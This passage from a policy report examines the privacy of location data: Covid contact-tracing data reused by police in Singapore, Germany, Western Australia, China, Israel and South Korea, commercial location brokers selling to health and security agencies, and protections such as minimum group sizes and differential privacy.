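A comment, a picture or a trajectory usually comes from one person, while a PDFM place embedding summarises an area with at least hundreds of residents and often many thousands. Someone who reversed the embedding perfectly would obtain the area's search and visit figures, which are probably recoverable to some extent because Google trains the model to rebuild them. To learn about an individual, they would then need a further attack, like the membership inference that Pyrgelis and colleagues carried out on counts.

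The risk is probably highest in small places. Suppose a rural postal code has one small clinic with 60 visits a month, and a patient who goes three times a week makes about 13 of them, over a fifth. If the patient moves away, the clinic's busyness falls, and someone with embeddings for both months could look for the change. This comparison became possible with the monthly versions, because the 2024 version gave only one embedding per area. Compressing thousands of values into a few hundred might erase the change, especially where the clinic shares a category with other places.

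Agarwal and colleagues accept that techniques such as differential privacy "will need to be applied" if the model takes in more sensitive data about sparser populations. Google has since helped build embeddings for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where searches are sparse, so at least part of that condition may already be met.

A direct test would be to train the model with and without one resident's searches and visits, and measure how much the area's embedding changes. Only Google could run this test, because it has released the embeddings but not the records behind them.

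## Public-health location tools later used by police and security agencies

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments kept records of whom people had met and where they had been, so that health officials could find those at risk of infection. In several countries, police or other officials then used these records or systems for other purposes. In Israel, the health ministry instead borrowed a tracking system from a security agency. These cases all involve data and apps, and there seems to be no documented case of police using a model that a health agency had trained on movement data, or extracting records from such a model.

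### TraceTogether in Singapore

Singapore's TraceTogether app, and later a small wearable token, used Bluetooth to log which other users a person had been near. The log did not include locations. It stayed encrypted on the device for 25 days and went to the health ministry only if the person tested positive. A separate system, SafeEntry, logged which premises people entered and when, and Smart Nation, the government's digital programme, kept those records on a government server. If someone carrying a token had visited a clinic, the token would have recorded which other users were nearby in the waiting room, and SafeEntry would have recorded that the person was at a clinic.

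The minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament in June 2020 that the data was "only used for contact tracing" (Balakrishnan, 2020, *TraceTogether Programme*), but police already had the power to obtain it. On 4 January 2021, Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, said that police could obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including TraceTogether data (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The next day, Balakrishnan admitted that he had not thought of the Criminal Procedure Code when he made his June statement (Balakrishnan, 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*). Three days later, the government acknowledged its error and promised a law in a statement from the digital ministry (MDDI, 2021, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*).

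Police had used the power once, to investigate a murder in May 2020. They obtained no useful data because the suspect's phone did not have the app, according to Tan's (2021) speech on the *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*.

Parliament passed that Bill in February 2021. It limits public agencies to using the data for contact tracing, with an exception for seven categories of serious crime:

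- unlawful use or possession of weapons, explosives or corrosive substances
- terrorism
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately causing life-threatening injury
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody by someone likely to harm others
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- rape and other serious sexual assault.

An official who uses the data for any other purpose faces a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. The restrictions override every other law, and ministers cannot add crimes to the list by regulation. Tan said that only officers of inspector rank or above could request data, and that they needed approval from the Criminal Investigation Department. However, if a court tries a serious and a minor offence together, the data may in practice count towards both, as Tan thought it would not be feasible to separate them.

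Police do not seem to have used the exception. In April 2022, the home affairs minister said the 2020 murder was still the only case in which police had requested TraceTogether data (Shanmugam, 2022, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data for Criminal Investigations*).

The government shut down TraceTogether and SafeEntry in January 2024. By 1 February it had deleted all the personal data except the TraceTogether data on the murder, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). Police will keep that data indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence. It is unclear what the data contains, since Tan had said that police obtained nothing useful. The duty to delete in the Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) covers the tracing systems and any copies that agencies used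 for contact tracing, but it appears not to cover a copy that police took for an investigation.

### The Luca app in Germany

The Luca app replaced the paper lists on which German restaurants and bars had to record their guests. Users entered their name and contact details, scanned a code on arrival and logged out when they left. The data was encrypted, and DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) explains that the local health office and the venue both had to agree before anyone could read it.

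A minister had promised that police would not see guests' data, and since November 2020 Germany's Infection Protection Act had also banned the use of such contact data for anything except tracing infections.

On the night of 29 November 2021, a 39-year-old man suffered severe head injuries outside a restaurant in Mainz, and he died some days later. To find witnesses, police asked the health office, with the public prosecutor's agreement, for the Luca data of everyone who had been in the restaurant at the time. *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (Murphy, 2022) cites reports that the health office then simulated an infection there. The health office's cooperation made it unnecessary to break the encryption, which could protect the data only if the office refused.

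The story came out in early January 2022. The state's data protection commissioner announced an investigation in LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022) and said the authorities involved had admitted that the use was not permitted. IAPP's *Police use COVID-19 tracking data to identify witnesses* (2022) reports that prosecutors also apologised to the people police had contacted.

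The health office sent police a spreadsheet with the details of 48 Luca users, according to LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's annual report for 2022. Police contacted some of these users, and separately collected 21 paper forms from the restaurant. The report corrected the commissioner's first figure of 21 people affected, which most press coverage also gave.

Despite the early admission, the authorities disagreed about whether the access was lawful. The commissioner found the use of both the app data and the paper forms unlawful and filed a formal objection with the state's justice ministry. But the chief public prosecutor in Koblenz, who supervises the Mainz office, reviewed the files and decided that the access had been lawful. The justice minister reported the prosecutor's decision in *Nutzung von Corona-Kontaktdaten* (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, 2022) but would give the reasons only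 in a confidential session.

The same review covered other cases since the ban, all involving paper lists. The chief prosecutor approved the use of lists in two investigations of attempted manslaughter and one of gang theft, because he considered the crimes serious enough to outweigh the guests' interest in privacy. The commissioner reads the statute as containing no such balancing test. In another case, police used a contact form to identify a man accused of sexually insulting a waitress. Mainz prosecutors dropped the case because they considered the form unusable, and the chief prosecutor agreed.

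The federal parliament did not clarify when prosecutors may use contact data, but the question soon mattered little in practice. The state had stopped requiring restaurants to register guests in February 2022 and cancelled its contract with Luca. In March the contact-registration rules in the Infection Protection Act lapsed, and the revised Act no longer lets authorities order such registration, so the minister saw no need for further action. Luca's developer said it often received requests from law enforcement and routinely refused them, so the Mainz case was unusual mainly because a health office agreed to help the police.

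### SafeWA in Western Australia

SafeWA was a check-in app for venues in Western Australia, where registration became compulsory in December 2020. The state government promised that the records "would only be used for the purpose of COVID-19 contact tracing" (Armidale Express, *WA police accessed contact tracing data*). By mid-2021, people had checked in more than 245 million times.

According to Bay Post's *Top WA cop defends accessing tracing data*, police obtained SafeWA data twice to look for witnesses, once to the murder of Nick Martin, a senior motorcycle gang member shot at a Perth racetrack in December 2020, and once to a stabbing the following March. Both requests were lawful because the promise to limit the data's use was not written into law.

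In April 2021, Western Australia's premier, Mark McGowan, learned that police were accessing data from the state's Covid check-in app and asked them to stop. The police commissioner, Chris Dawson, refused, saying officers were doing their jobs with information the law allowed them to have. iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data* reports that his refusal forced the government to introduce legislation, which is when the public learned of the two police requests for the data.

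The new law took effect in June 2021. It allows check-in records, both on paper and in the app, to be used only for contact tracing, and has no exception like Singapore's for police investigations. Businesses must destroy paper records after 28 days. Owners who fail to do so face up to a year in jail and a A$20,000 fine, according to InnovationAus' *WA Police accessed COVID check-in app data*.

### Red health codes for bank depositors in Henan

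China's health codes combined identity, test results and travel history into a colour shown on a person's phone. A green code let its holder enter buildings and use public transport, while a red code barred the holder from both and could lead to quarantine. Local governments ran the codes for epidemic control. China's Personal Information Protection Law has required a clear purpose for any use of personal data since it took effect in November 2021.

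In April 2022, several rural banks in Henan province froze withdrawals. Depositors planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, and in June many of them found that their health codes had turned red, although they had no known exposure to Covid-19. They posted screenshots online, and the story spread quickly in the Chinese press.

Zhengzhou's discipline commission confirmed that officials had ordered red codes for 1,317 depositors. Of these, 446 had scanned a code on arriving in the city. The other 871 had scanned a Zhengzhou code from elsewhere without travelling to the city. The commission punished five officials and removed the most senior from office. The National Health Commission then repeated that local governments must not change codes for reasons unrelated to the epidemic.

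Unlike the police in Mainz or Perth, the officials in Henan changed the system's output to prevent depositors from travelling. They already knew who the depositors were, so they did not need to read anyone's movements. Neither encryption nor a ban on police access to location records would have stopped them.

### The Shin Bet's phone tracking in Israel

Israel's domestic security agency, the Shin Bet, had for many years collected phone metadata, including locations, from the country's operators to combat terrorism. In March 2020 the government used emergency regulations to extend this system to contact tracing. The health ministry sent the agency the details of infected people, the agency identified people whose phones had been close to theirs, and the ministry texted those people to tell them to isolate. The tracking didn't require an app, and people could not opt out of it.

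Israel's Supreme Court ruled in April 2020 that the government could not continue the Shin Bet security agency's tracking under emergency regulations alone and needed a law from parliament, which passed one in July. The tracking was not very accurate. Israel's State Comptroller reported in October 2020 that about 3.5% of the people the Shin Bet identified later tested positive, compared with about 24% of those identified through interviews by health investigators. In March 2021 the court limited the tracking to infected people who refused to cooperate with such interviews. The government revived the programme for a few days in late 2021, when the Omicron variant appeared.

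In May 2021, during clashes between Israeli police and Palestinians at the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem, people who had been near the mosque received text messages accusing them of taking part in violence there and warning that Israeli intelligence would hold them to account. Some recipients said they had only been praying, or that they lived or worked nearby. Israeli rights groups objected that the intelligence agency was using its mass phone tracking to intimidate people. The attorney general later accepted that some people had received the message by mistake, but defended the agency's use of the technology.

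As with the health ministry's messages, an agency selected phones by location and texted their owners. The Shin Bet's access to the phone records predated the pandemic and did not depend on it, so this was not a case of health data reaching a security agency. The court's rulings restricted what the agency could do for the health ministry but did not change its counter-terrorism powers.

### Phone-tower records in South Korea

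After an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, in 2015, South Korea's parliament amended the Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act to let health authorities obtain the locations of people who were or might be infected from phone operators. The police acted as intermediaries for these requests in the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic.

In May 2020 an outbreak began in the nightclubs of Itaewon, a district of Seoul. Officials asked phone operators to identify everyone whose phone had connected to towers near the clubs for at least half an hour late at night over a period of about two weeks. This was a geofence request, a demand for data on every device inside a given area during a given time. The operators supplied the names and contact details of about 10,900 people, whom officials told to get tested. Many had never entered a club, because the towers also served nearby restaurants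 and streets. Some of the clubs catered to gay men, so a message about Itaewon could prompt unwelcome questions at home or at work.

One recipient filed a constitutional complaint in July 2020 with support from civil-liberties groups. The Constitutional Court upheld the law in April 2024 but declined to rule on the Itaewon request, because the collection was over and officials had deleted the data. There is no well-known case of Korean police using the tower records to investigate crime.

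### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who could read identifiable records | Law at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | The user's device held them, and the health ministry after a positive test | General police powers applied | New law with an exception for serious crime |
| Luca | The health office, if the venue agreed | Ban on other uses | Commissioner and chief prosecutor disagreed, and the state cancelled the contract |
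| SafeWA | The state government | General police powers applied | New law with no exception for police |
| Henan health codes | Local and provincial government | General data-protection law | Five officials punished |
| Shin Bet tracking | The Shin Bet | Emergency regulations, then a statute | Court limited the health use, which then ended |
| South Korean tower records | Phone operators, and health authorities on request | Statute passed before the pandemic | Court upheld the statute |

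Ministers' promises gave little protection without a statute. Police in Singapore and Western Australia could lawfully take the data despite those promises, and police in Western Australia continued to claim that right after the premier asked them to stop. Germany's statutory ban did not prevent the Mainz request either, but it gave the commissioner grounds to condemn the request and led prosecutors to drop the waitress's case.

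Each system's design affected how many people a single police request could expose. To get TraceTogether data, police had to require a particular person to hand over a phone or token, unless that person had already uploaded the log. With Luca and SafeWA, they could request data on everyone who had been at a venue, nearly all of whom were at most witnesses. Some countries used exposure-notification apps that never sent contact logs to a central server, which left police with even less to request.

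These episodes became public because people outside the agencies noticed them or asked about them. Police in Mainz called witnesses, depositors in Henan saw a red code, and a member of parliament in Singapore asked a direct question. If police ran a health agency's mobility model on a suspect's recent locations, nobody outside the two agencies would notice, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that this has never happened.

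Singapore's statute also shows how a law written for data might not cover a trained model. The restrictions cover only data that identifies someone, "by itself or with other information", and exclude aggregated and de-identified data. Anonymising personal data does not count as using it. A health agency could therefore remove the names from contact logs, train a model on them and give the model to the police, and the statute would probably not apply. A lawyer for someone in the training data could argue that the records remained identifiable, as the studies of uniqueness suggest. But the Bill's explanatory notes give removing identifying particulars as an example of de-identification, which supports the agency's position.

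More recent transfers from health to enforcement agencies have involved other kinds of data. In July 2025, the US agency that runs Medicaid agreed to give immigration officers access to enrollees' records, including home addresses, which are more useful than trajectories for finding people at home. A federal judge at first blocked the use of the records in the states that had sued, then in December 2025 allowed officers to use basic details such as addresses.

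### Trust and app use after disclosure

Ministers, regulators and commentators predicted that these disclosures would damage trust. *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, from the American think tank CSIS, made the prediction in its title. In Germany, a senior Green politician warned that misuse of Luca could undermine confidence in such apps, and some politicians urged people to delete Luca. There is much less evidence of what people did afterwards.

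The best figures come from Singapore, where few users left TraceTogether after news broke in early January 2021 that police could access its data. Participation was 78% at the time and above 80% by 1 February, according to MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act On The Use Of Personal Digital* (2021). By the end of April it had reached about 92% of people over the age of six, or 4.9 million users. Only 1,155 people had asked to leave by then, Balakrishnan told parliament in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (2021).

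These numbers are a poor measure of trust, however. The government had announced that people would need TraceTogether to enter some public places, and The Vibes' *Singapore admits police can access contact tracing data* gives this decision as one reason for the rise in take-up before the disclosure. Someone who distrusted the programme but wanted to visit a shopping centre had good reason to stay registered. The figures also count everyone who had downloaded the app or collected a token, including people who switched off Bluetooth or didn't carry the token. Some of the increase may also be due to the figures changing from a share of the whole population to a share of people over six.

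Western Australia's 245 million check-ins have the same weakness, because registration was compulsory. A better measure would be the number of encounters logged per user per day, before and after the disclosure. Singapore's system stored those logs on users' devices, so the government may not have been able to calculate that number.

### Whether grave crimes justify access

Balakrishnan pointed out that police can already obtain phone and bank records despite privacy laws, and argued that no class of data should be out of reach when lives are at stake. Tan asked members of parliament to imagine police trying to prevent a second terrorist attack after a first. Contact logs might identify the attackers' accomplices within hours. The example is fair, since a record of who had spent time near an attacker might not exist anywhere else.

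The comparison with bank records is less convincing. Banks keep records for their own business, whether or not police can see them, but contact logs exist only for public health and quickly lose value if people stop cooperating, because the system logs an encounter only when both people take part. If 80% of people take part and mix at random, it captures 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of encounters. If distrust of the police then led one person in twenty to drop out, participation would fall to 75% and the system would capture 56% of encounters, about an eighth fewer than before.

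The known benefits to the police are small by comparison. Singapore's one request produced nothing useful. In Mainz, at least 21 guests were able to help police with their enquiries, according to Murphy, but the commissioner and the justice minister do not say whether the guests helped to explain the man's death. John Quigley, the minister who defended Western Australia's ban, was confident that it would not hamper investigations, because police had "far more sophisticated methods of locating someone's whereabouts". A contact log could still save lives in a future case, but a government would have to weigh that chance against a more certain harm to disease control.

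If a government wants to allow police access to the data, it has good reason to tell people before collecting it. Sylvia Lim (2021), an opposition member of Singapore's parliament, argued in a speech on the *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* that the government could have avoided the outcry by being clear from the start. Telling people might have lowered participation, particularly among those with reason to avoid the police, who can spread an infection as easily as anyone else, but it would have let them make an informed choice.

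A fixed list of crimes also seems safer than weighing each case separately. Several members of Singapore's parliament wanted to add other offences, such as molestation. Tan agreed that the data would help solve them but refused to extend the list. The chief prosecutor in Koblenz, who weighed each case separately, considered gang theft serious enough to justify access, although it would not have qualified in Singapore.

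## The commercial market that supplies both health and security agencies

Police in Singapore and Germany had to get contact-tracing data from a health system or its users. Location data from apps and advertising, however, are for sale, so a security agency can buy its own copy. It can still use that copy if a health agency refuses to share its own data or deletes them.

### From a phone app to a buyer

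Suppose Mara opens a weather app with location permission in the clinic's waiting room in Harbour at 18:20 on Tuesday. Her location can leave the phone by two routes.

The first is through software development kits, packages of another company's code that app developers often build into their apps in return for payment or useful features. The kit sends its maker the phone's position and the time, usually with the phone's advertising identifier. SafeGraph, an American location-data company, got data this way, according to ADN America's *CDC used phone location data to watch churches, schools during COVID-19 lockdowns* (2022).

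The second route is the advertising auction. Along with the phone's position and advertising identifier, the bid request for an ad can include the phone's internet address, its model and the name of the app. Cox (2026) reports in *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* that the apps that feed this market include dating services and fitness trackers, so the app's name alone can be revealing.

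An aggregator then combines data from many apps. The weather app's developer may have only Mara's visit to the clinic, while a game she plays at home supplies her location in the evenings. Both sets of points carry the same advertising identifier, so the aggregator can join them into one trajectory accurate to within metres. Mara can reset the identifier, but a new one that appears at the same house every night and the same office every day is easy to match to the old one.

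| Who has the data | What they have about the clinic visit | What identifies Mara's phone |
|---|---|---|
| App developer | Position and time | Advertising identifier, and her account details if she registered |
| Companies in the ad auction | Position (sometimes a guess), time and name of the app | Advertising identifier, internet address and phone model |
| Aggregator | The visit and her positions from other apps | Advertising identifier |
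| Broker selling device records | The same, often matched to named places | Advertising identifier, or a code that replaces it |
| Health agency buying counts | One visit in the clinic's total | Nothing |
| Security agency buying a search tool | The visit and the phone's other movements | Advertising identifier or a replacement code |

One company may be both aggregator and broker. Some brokers replace the advertising identifier with a hash, a fixed-length code that nobody can directly turn back into the original. But the same identifier always produces the same hash, so Mara's location points stay linked. Someone with a list of advertising identifiers can also hash each one and look for matches, unless the broker mixed in a secret key.

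### The CDC's purchase from SafeGraph

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first received SafeGraph's data for free, then paid $420,000 for a year's access, according to Make Tech Easier's *Location Data Used by CDC to Track COVID Compliance*. The data came from at least 20 million phones a day, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Ron Johnson (2022), so the CDC paid about two cents per phone for the year.

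The CDC bought aggregated data. SafeGraph's aggregated products give the number of visits to each shop, school or clinic, how long visitors stayed, where else they went, and which census block groups they came from. Block groups are small areas that usually have 600 to 3,000 residents.

In 2022 Cox, then a reporter at Vice, obtained CDC documents from the previous year that explained what the agency wanted the data for. They described the data as critical to the pandemic response and gave two examples, hourly monitoring of activity in curfew zones and counts of visits to pharmacies that were giving vaccines. Other proposed uses were to:

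- compare visits to each school with those in 2019
- check compliance with border closures and curfews
- examine how well public policy was working in the Navajo Nation, a Native American territory.

The CDC also planned uses unrelated to Covid-19, such as studying trips to parks, physical activity and migration after natural disasters. Pixel Envy's *The CDC Paid for Location Data From Millions of Phones* quotes Cox's conclusion that the agency cited Covid-19 to get the data faster but intended to use them more generally. According to the documents, the data would be available for "agency-wide use".

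Zach Edwards, a security analyst who reviewed the documents, criticised the list of uses as deliberately open-ended. The list included visits to churches and between neighbours, and several analyses of violence. Most of these are ordinary public-health research, and a CDC analyst could not have used the counts to follow one person. But a police force deciding where to enforce a curfew would need the same hourly counts of activity in the curfew zone. There is no sign that the CDC gave police these counts.

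### Canada's use of phone data

The Public Health Agency of Canada relied on data about just under 14 million people, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into the collection and use of de-identified mobility data* (2023). The agency's two suppliers were the phone operator TELUS and BlueDot, a Toronto company that analyses disease outbreaks.

BlueDot got its data from two companies. Pelmorex, which runs the Weather Network app, gave it only aggregated data. Veraset, an American broker, gave it records of individual devices, identified by hashed codes. Veraset had bought its data from apps, makers of software development kits and other aggregators. BlueDot gave the health agency daily figures such as how many devices visited parks and hospitals, how far devices travelled from home, and how many moved between two health regions.

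TELUS let seven government employees query records of nine million devices on its own system but did not let them copy the records. They could take away only results that covered more than 20 devices and at least one day and one census subdivision, which is roughly a municipality. TELUS checked the results before releasing them, and its terms barred the agency from trying to identify anyone.

In December 2021 the agency advertised for a supplier to continue the work. Press coverage followed, and twelve people complained to the privacy commissioner. Under Canadian case law, the Privacy Act applies only if there is a "serious possibility" that someone could identify a person from the data, alone or with other information. In May 2023 the commissioner found no such possibility and ruled that the complaints were not well-founded. The commissioner relied on the combination of aggregation, restricted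 access and contracts, cited the uniqueness study by de Montjoye and colleagues, and did not treat the removal of names as sufficient.

That reasoning is sound for the counts the agency took from TELUS, but it is weaker on three other points. One is the minimum group size for BlueDot's figures, which the commissioner described as consistent with government guidance. The guidance suggests a minimum of 10 people for public releases of less sensitive data and 20 for more sensitive data. BlueDot applied a minimum of five devices until 17 January 2022, when the agency asked for 20. The contract ended two months later, so the lower minimum applied for most of its two years. Five is below both figures in the guidance, and below the threshold of 11 from a court case that the commissioner said BlueDot had exceeded. The lower minimum did have some support, since the guidance is only a starting point,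 Statistics Canada had set a precedent for it, and the commissioner wrote that many Canadian experts accept minimums between 5 and 20.

The second weakness is TELUS's hashing. The commissioner described it as nearly impossible to reverse, which is true of a long random input, but a phone number has only ten digits. A graphics card can calculate a billion hashes a second, so anyone with the records could hash all ten billion possible numbers in about ten seconds and look up the matches. TELUS hashed each identifier more than once, which would only multiply the time. Unless it also used a secret key, the limits on access protected its customers much more than the hashing did.

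Third, the ruling mainly covers the last step of the supply chain, because the commissioner did not examine whether the suppliers had collected the data lawfully. BlueDot said that Pelmorex obtained its users' consent. Veraset wrote in its privacy policy that its data came from "trusted" third parties, but did not explain how they obtained consent.

The commissioner also criticised the government for not telling the public enough. Citizen Lab's *Mobility Data and Canadian Privacy Law Explained* (2022) notes that the health agency had received data since March 2020, but the public learned of it only through the December 2021 advertisement. The government replied that it had announced its support for BlueDot and published movement trends on a website with 1.7 million visitors. The announcement had not mentioned location data. The commissioner's office had also offered to review how TELUS removed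 identifying details, but neither TELUS nor the government's research centre accepted.

According to a timeline from the House of Commons of Canada, the health agency's privacy staff saw no concern with BlueDot's data in March 2020, because nobody kept a code that could link the data back to a person. In May 2022, a parliamentary committee concluded that the law did not deal adequately with data stripped of identifying details, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Report on government access to mobility data*.

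The data were less useful for forecasting than the agency had hoped. NCCID reports that they became less helpful for predicting outbreaks once the virus was spreading widely. They were most useful for checking whether people moved less when a province tightened its rules, a check that requires only counts.

### What border and immigration officers can buy

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) bought data from the online advertising industry and used it to track people's precise movements over time. Cox reported this in March 2026, citing an internal document from the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department. CBP needed records of individual phones' movements, whereas the CDC paid for counts of visits.

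The health and security supply chains overlap at the apps, though none of these contracts shows one broker selling the same dataset to both kinds of agency. Games, weather services and other apps supply positions to aggregators, who can resell them to several brokers. Once Mara's position has left the weather app, neither she nor its developer can easily control whether it ends up in a health agency's count or a border officer's search results.

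Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which finds and deports people without a right to remain in the United States, has bought similar tools, including Penlink's Webloc. A user draws a shape on a map, chooses a period and sees the phones that were there, then can trace one of them to its overnight location. This gives the user the results of a geofence request without needing a phone operator to agree. ICE has also told suppliers that it wants more advertising data for its investigations.

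A leaked list of the analytical tools available across ICE became public in July 2026. Cushing (2026) reports that it includes location data harvested from smartphones and a national database of number-plate sightings. The list apparently dates from 2024, so ICE may have dropped some of the tools since. The list also omits newer tools such as ImmigrationOS. It shows which tools officers could use, but not how often they used them or against whom.

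ICE's budget for 2025 was $28.7 billion, nearly three times the previous year's, according to *ICE Is Going on a Surveillance Shopping Spree* (Quintin, 2026).

Internal safeguards have failed before. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had bought phone location data without first completing the required privacy assessments. In March 2026 about 70 members of Congress asked the inspector general to open a new investigation into ICE's purchases.

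### Intelligence agencies and the FBI

A panel advising the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates American intelligence agencies, found that the agencies did not know how much commercial data they were collecting, what types it included, or what they were doing with it. Baumohl (2023), in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, describes the panel's report, which ODNI partly declassified that year.

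ODNI responded in May 2024 with common rules for buying and handling commercial data, including special requirements for data that an agency considers sensitive (Just Security, *Assessing the Intelligence Community’s Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*). A later policy, amended in February 2025, requires agencies to assess and approve purchases of sensitive data, protect the data and report on them. The review in *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data* (2026) did not verify whether every agency follows the policy.

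ODNI also planned a single portal through which intelligence agencies could use commercial data, including locations from mobile ads, according to contract documents seen by The Intercept (2025). A single portal could make searches easier to log and audit. It would also make it easier to combine datasets that separate agencies now hold.

In September 2026 ODNI published its first report on the agencies' commercial data. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) describes it as short. The report restates the rules, gives statistics on how much sensitive data the agencies buy, and includes some of the uses and spending.

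Purchase statistics are a poor guide to how closely agencies watch people, because one contract can cover 20 million phones and an agency might search the data once or a million times. The number of searches for Americans would be a better guide. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it stored American phone locations separately, that staff needed special permission to search them, and that it had granted permission five times in two and a half years.

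The agency has since been less specific. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Wyden asked its director, James Adams, whether it was still buying Americans' location data without a warrant. According to Biometric Update, Adams did not answer yes or no but said the agency's purchases followed the law and protected information about Americans.

The FBI said in 2023 that it had bought location data but no longer did, according to Tech Newsday's *FBI resumes buying Americans’ location data from brokers for investigations*. At a 2026 hearing, FBI director Kash Patel confirmed that the bureau was buying commercial data and said this was consistent with the Constitution and the law on electronic communications (SOFX, 2026).

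Critics argue that agencies buy data to avoid legal limits that would apply if they demanded the same data from a phone company. EPIC made this argument in a joint comment to the White House budget office, which had asked how agencies should handle commercial data. Whether American law requires a warrant for these purchases is disputed. Even if every purchase is legal, an agency's assurance that it follows the law does not reveal to the public how many people it has searched for.

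### What law-enforcement agencies do not disclose

Sherman argues that the September report widened the gap between intelligence agencies and the rest of the government. Federal law-enforcement agencies publish no comparable account of what data they buy and how they use it, and Sherman wants Congress to require one.

ODNI's rules and report do not cover ICE or CBP, which are not members of the intelligence community. They also do not cover the FBI's ordinary criminal investigations, because the FBI is a member only for its intelligence work. This gap matters because law-enforcement agencies can act directly on what they find. A border or immigration officer, for example, can use a phone's location to find and detain its owner.

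Most of what the public knows about these agencies' purchases comes from leaks, procurement notices and records requests. Cox's article on CBP relied mainly on records requests, and the list of ICE's tools was leaked. Such sources are good evidence that a purchase took place but are usually too patchy to show its scale. They also tend to appear late, sometimes after the agency has changed suppliers.

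Agencies have a reasonable case for keeping the names of apps and current targets secret, because a suspect who knows which apps supply the data can delete them. That case does not extend to yearly figures for contracts, spending and searches, which would be of little use to a suspect. In a June 2026 study of purchases by European intelligence agencies, the think tank interface recommended that oversight bodies regularly review the logs of the services they supervise and assess what those services use bought data for. Such a review could examine individual searches without making them public.

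### AI tools and purchased location data

Both health and security contractors advertise AI, but there is much less public information about AI applied to purchased location data. BlueDot describes itself as a specialist in using AI to monitor infectious diseases, and says its platform detected the Wuhan outbreak in December 2019. The figures it supplied to Canada's health agency were counts, percentages and distances, which ordinary arithmetic can produce. The agency's own team, however, explored combining movement data with hospital admissions and case rates in disease models.

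On the security side, the most ambitious documented plan is a $125 million contract that ICE awarded to Thomson Reuters Special Services in September 2026. According to *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026), the service is meant to monitor a million people continuously and identify possible crime and fraud before they happen. In an earlier request to suppliers, ICE asked for data including location information, court records, social media posts and international travel data.

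ICE had pursued the same aim under an earlier contract. From September 2020 to March 2025, another contractor, CACI, ran a monitoring and alert service for ICE that also had to be able to cover a million people. ICE committed about $106 million to it. The contract required real-time data from various sources, and ICE wanted to be able to share the results with partners outside the United States. Wilkinson cites no results from the service, such as how many alerts were correct.

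Patrick Eddington, a critic of the plan, said most available research shows that nobody can consistently predict who will become a criminal. The department would not say what prevents misuse, because it does not comment on "law enforcement sensitive methods". The documents show what ICE wants to predict and what data it has considered, but not whether Thomson Reuters will supply phone locations, whether a trained model will use them, or whether its predictions will be accurate.

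CBP's tracking and Webloc's map searches do not need a trained model either. A database that sorts positions by phone, place and time is enough to find Mara at the clinic and follow her home. There appears to be no public record of a government agency training a mobility prediction model on data it bought from a broker, but so little is disclosed that this is only weak evidence that none has. Brokers' device records would be suitable training data, and unlike the six-minute car trips in UniTraj, they can cover months of a person's movements.

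## Technical protections: aggregation, noise, private training and synthetic data

Device records from a broker usually have no protection beyond a code in place of a name. Phone operators, health agencies and model developers can do much more before they share anything. They can release counts instead of records, add random noise, limit what a model learns from each person, or publish artificial trajectories. Most of these methods reduce accuracy somewhat, and only some come with a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

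### Counts and minimum group sizes

Publishers of aggregated data usually remove counts below a minimum, as TELUS did with its results for Canada's health agency. Large counts stay exact, so forecasts for cities lose no accuracy, but the agency can no longer see the few people who carry an infection from one village to the next.

The rule ensures that no published number describes a very small group, but it does not stop readers from calculating a hidden number from the published ones. Suppose an operator reports that 260 people left a village on Tuesday, 180 of them for Centre and 73 for Northside, but hides the number who went to Harbour, the only other destination. Readers can subtract 180 and 73 from 260 to find that 7 people went to Harbour.

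Overlapping tables cause the same problem even when every count is large. In the earlier example, 1,840 phones used the Harbour towers between 18:00 and 19:00 on Tuesday. If the operator also gives a transport planner a count of 1,839 for the same hour and towers, leaving out H1, the tower next to the clinic, then one phone used only H1. Repeating the subtraction for later hours shows when that phone left. A publisher can check each new table against its own earlier ones, but not against tables that other companies release about the same people.

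### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces an exact result with a partly random one, so that any one person's data makes little difference to what the public sees. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let *A* be the procedure that produces the published result. *A* is *ε*-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*A*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*A*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

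Here exp(*ε*) is about 2.718 raised to the power *ε*. A common variant adds a very small number, *δ*, to the right-hand side, which allows a slight chance that the limit fails. Buchholz, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?*, describe values of *ε* up to 1 as strong and up to 10 as realistic.

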